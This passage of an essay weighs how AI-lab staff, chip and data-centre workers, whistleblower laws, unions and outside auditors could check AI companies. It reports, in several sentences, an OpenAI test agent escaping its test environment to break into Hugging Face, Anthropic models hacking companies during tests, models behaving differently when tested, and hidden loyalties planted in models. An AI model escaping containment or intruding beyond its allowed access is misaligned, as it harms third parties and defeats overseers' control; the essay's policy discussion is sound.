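Drago and Laine also think that robots are further away than AI that can do office work. Technicians in chip plants and electricians in data centres may therefore remain necessary for longer than many of the researchers. This is discouraging because the chip workers at Samsung bargained for a larger share of profits, while the public-spirited demands came mostly from laboratory staff. Ordinary factory automation may also weaken the technicians' position, as the April rally at Samsung suggested.

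### Six conditions, two groups

The table applies the six conditions from the historical cases to both groups. As before, the entries are judgements.

| Condition | Laboratory staff | Chip-plant and data-centre workers |
|---|---|---|
| Wider movement | Partly | Partly |
| Blocked bargaining | Not over pay; largely over what they build | No in South Korea; partly elsewhere |
| Ties to other people | A few | A few |
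| Dependence on the employer | Partly | Partly |
| Members can bind their leaders | No | Yes at Samsung; unclear elsewhere |
| Hard to replace | Yes, but less each year | Yes, for skilled and physical work |

Public concern about AI is now widespread. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an exit poll at that month's American elections, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But people worry about very different things. *Americans Are Raising the Alarm on AI Harms* (Blackburn, 2026), a newspaper article by a Republican senator, covers loss of human control, sexual abuse images, musicians' copyright and electricity bills. Voters' shared concern does not yet amount to a movement that a strike could join.

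Laboratory staff can easily bargain over their own terms because companies compete for them with high pay and shares, and a researcher who wants more money can threaten to move to another company. Bargaining over the purpose of their work is harder, and only those who already care about it have a reason to try. Most chip workers can also bargain over pay, though TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, has long operated without a strong union.

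AI-era workers have some ties to outsiders, but these are much weaker than the San Francisco dockers' long-standing ties to anti-apartheid campaigners. DeepMind's staff in London are organising through a union that mainly represents postal and telecoms workers. Many American data-centre electricians belong to a union with members in other industries. In Washington, labour groups and AI safety campaigners both criticised a draft law that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI models, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026).

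Workers depend on their employers most clearly for money. A researcher with $5 million in her employer's shares would lose $500,000 if she joined a campaign that lowered the company's value by a tenth, even if she kept her job, while a docker who joins a one-day political stoppage loses a day's pay. Samsung's chip workers also have a stake in their employer, though a smaller one, through their share bonuses. Many researchers in the United States also hold work visas, and usually have only 60 days to find another employer if they lose their jobs.

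Employers have used the money to buy silence. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down after journalists reported this. In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a right to warn the public. His choice shows that some staff will risk a fortune for a broad cause, but also how much the company could ask them to risk.

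Members of an organisation that takes binding votes can be fairly sure that others will join them if they act. Apart from the mass threat to resign from OpenAI in 2023, staff at AI laboratories have had only letters, which don't commit the people who sign them to anything. Samsung's unions do hold binding votes, and their members used them to approve bonuses for chip workers.

Staff at AI laboratories are still hard to replace, but they are building systems that could replace them. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used its AI model, Claude, in about 60 per cent of their work. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. These are self-reported estimates from one company, and AI developers have delegated much more since. Companies still need workers to direct and check AI systems, but they may need far fewer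 of these workers.

### What insiders know, and what they have to lose

The best argument for relying on laboratory staff is that they are the first to know when something goes wrong. In July 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was testing escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

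But a researcher may understand a model well and know nothing about the contract under which a government will use it. Knowing how likely an accident is also does not settle how much risk other people should bear for the sake of new medicines or a military advantage.

Some staff have also spoken publicly about the dangers even when doing so harmed their own interests. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could escape human control. Blackburn wrote that his warning had "sent shockwaves through Washington". Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) also reported growing alarm, as senators discussed requiring AI companies to take reasonable precautions. It is hard to separate his effect from that of July's break-ins, or of the industry leaders who called for slower development in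 the same week. One person's resignation can draw attention to a danger, but politicians decide how to use that attention, and Blackburn used it to argue for an AI bill she had drafted months earlier.

Skilled researchers can usually find another job, so refusing is less risky for them. But someone who moves to a competitor is still working for the industry. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when the members who care most about quality leave first, an organisation loses the people most likely to complain. AI companies may likewise lose their most worried staff, leaving people who are on average more comfortable with what the company is doing.

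Wealth can make workers bolder, because someone who has already sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign, as few miners or dockers could. A stronger objection to relying on AI researchers is that they would not share some of the losses AI may cause. If AI escapes human control, they and their families are in as much danger as anyone, so self-interest gives them a reason to speak up. If it puts call-centre workers out of a job, or helps an army choose targets abroad, the researchers lose nothing and may grow richer. The public therefore has more reason to rely on them over dangers they share than over harms that fall on other people. Even when they share the danger, they may stay at work because they think a less careful competitor would otherwise build the technology first.

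### Who gave them a veto?

Nobody elected the employees of AI companies, and most are far better paid and educated than the public they might claim to protect. If they can block a decision they consider dangerous, they can also block one that most people want.

The same is true of the executives they work for. Staff who oppose a product's release are not usually overruling voters, because voters had no say in it. A lawful military contract is different, since an elected government has asked for the work. The contract may still be wrong, and nobody is obliged to help build a weapon. But employees who try to stop the government from getting the weapon from any supplier claim more authority than those who only decline to work on it.

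Staff are most justified when they refuse to help someone escape control altogether. An engineer who refuses to hide a secret loyalty in a model, or who reports a colleague for doing so, takes no decision away from the public. Many armies already require soldiers to disobey clearly criminal orders, and *AI-Enabled Coups* describes the kind of case where a similar rule would apply to engineers.

Legality is an imperfect guide, because a ruler who controls parliament and the courts can make his orders lawful. Poland's communist government, for example, outlawed independent unions. A better test is whether people can still remove the government by voting and criticise it without going to prison. Where they can, staff should usually limit themselves to refusing to do the work themselves, telling the public what they know and asking for a fair procedure, such as an independent review. One hard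 case is a lawful project that staff believe could kill millions of people before the next election. A veto by unelected staff might then be the lesser danger, but the public would have to trust their estimate of the risk as well as their motives.

### Bargaining before the numbers shrink

If people are going to lose their leverage, it makes sense to use it while many still have some. The history of oil states offers some support for this. A study that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it discovered oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per inhabitant.

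The difficulty is making a bargain last. Google's promise not to build AI for weapons lasted less than seven years, and the Polish government abandoned the Gdańsk agreement within sixteen months. Suppose a company would gain $200 million by breaking a promise to its staff, but a walkout would cost it $1 billion, so it keeps the promise. A few years later, AI does most of the work and a walkout would cost only $50 million, so the company breaks the promise. If a court could fine it $300 million for doing so, it would keep the promise whether or not anyone walked out.

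Early action therefore helps most when workers use it to win something that others can enforce after the workers lose their leverage. But workers may prefer to protect themselves, as the West Coast dockers did in their 1960 agreement on machines. AI staff could similarly trade their leverage for severance pay and shares.

Workers may also lose their leverage sooner than the technology suggests. Kulveit and colleagues argue that firms and individuals stop investing in human skills once they expect automation, even before it works. They also say AI would appeal to governments partly because it would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. A wave of refusals could make employers keener to automate, so workers who act early might shorten the period in which anyone can act. But waiting is worse if it means that workers first refuse when only ten of them are left.

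### Protection for people who speak up

A whistleblower needs much less leverage than a striker, because one person with evidence may be enough. In three legal systems, whistleblowers now have some protection or would gain it under current proposals.

California's law on the most advanced AI models, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers to punish employees for reporting catastrophic risks, but it protects only those whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. A safety tester should qualify, but an engineer in another team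 or a data-centre technician who notices something alarming may have to rely on general employment law, which mainly protects people who report illegal conduct.

The EU's general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and the European Commission runs a confidential channel for reports. The directive's main weakness is that it covers reports of a danger only if the danger involves a breach of the law. It also offers little practical help to someone dismissed in San Francisco.

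The American AI Whistleblower Protection Act would close some of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors nationwide who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. It would also stop employers from using contracts to remove these protections. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. It was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress does not pass it before early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

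Retaliation is hard to prove even under a strong law. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, not for her objections, but she denies discriminating against anyone. Sayidali and colleagues argue that employees draw their own conclusions from such cases, whether or not the dismissals were retaliation.

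Other laws could have the opposite effect. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) describes a proposal to make large military AI suppliers report on staff vetting, access controls and incidents such as theft or sabotage. Companies need to keep spies away from their models. But managers could also use closer monitoring to find out which employees talk to journalists or union organisers, unless the law clearly protects those conversations.

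### Refusing and organising

A right to refuse work on moral grounds, which DeepMind's staff have asked for, would let individuals follow their conscience. British doctors and nurses already have such a right over abortion, and hospitals provide abortions through other staff. Similarly, if 20 of an AI company's 100 engineers refused a military project, the company could give the work to the other 80 or to an AI system. The right would do more for the public if companies had to tell a regulator how many people refused a project and why, since outsiders would know to look more closely if refusals suddenly rose.

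Unions that include cleaners, data labellers and contractors as well as researchers would represent more of the people affected by a company's choices, and could keep going as the number of researchers falls. But the Samsung deal shows that a broad membership does not guarantee a broad policy. Such unions would need rules like those of the Gdańsk strike committee, which stopped the best-placed members from settling alone.

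The law also limits these workers' ability to strike for others. Britain bans strikes in support of another employer's workers, and American law bans most attempts to pressure one company by striking at another. But a South Korean law passed in August 2025 makes it easier for subcontractors' employees to bargain with the large company that controls their working conditions. It could help temporary workers at chip plants share in the bonuses, though it doesn't help people who will never work there.

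### Outsiders with a right to look

Independent evaluators depend least on employees' courage, because inspecting the company is their job. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. The bill would require developers of the most capable models to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and accept reviews by independent organisations. An earlier draft law proposed audits twice a year and fines of up to $1 million a day. Senators have separately discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products.

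By 1 December, Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act without the agreement of its other sponsor, Jay Obernolte. According to Lau and colleagues, the new version would require audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Audits make sense in those cases because the fewest employees would be watching. The new version would override only weaker state laws, while the July version would have brought the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control.

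The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. But President Donald Trump suggested in September that he would not sign a bill with new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so even a united Democratic party would need some Republican votes.

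Auditors have a reason to be lenient if the companies they audit choose and pay them, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use. Testing can also cause harm. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Auditors need honest employees to tell them what to look for, and they need a regulator or court that can stop a release when they find something, because an audit alone can only inform the public.

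*AI-Enabled Coups* also proposes safeguards that could still work without human staff. Developers could train AI systems to refuse to help with illegal seizures of power, have outsiders check them for hidden loyalties, and give several institutions access to the strongest systems. AI systems that reliably refused would restore part of the check that soldiers and officials now provide. But whoever controls their training could remove the refusal, so someone independent has to monitor the training.

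Drago and Laine warn on the Intelligence Curse website that institutions alone will not be stable while AI reduces people's economic value. A government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their labour could weaken an audit agency as easily as a union. Drago and Laine therefore also want technology that makes ordinary people more useful instead of replacing them. It is uncertain whether companies would choose such technology when full automation is cheaper. If they did, more people would keep some power to refuse, and the public would depend less on the judgement of a few workers.
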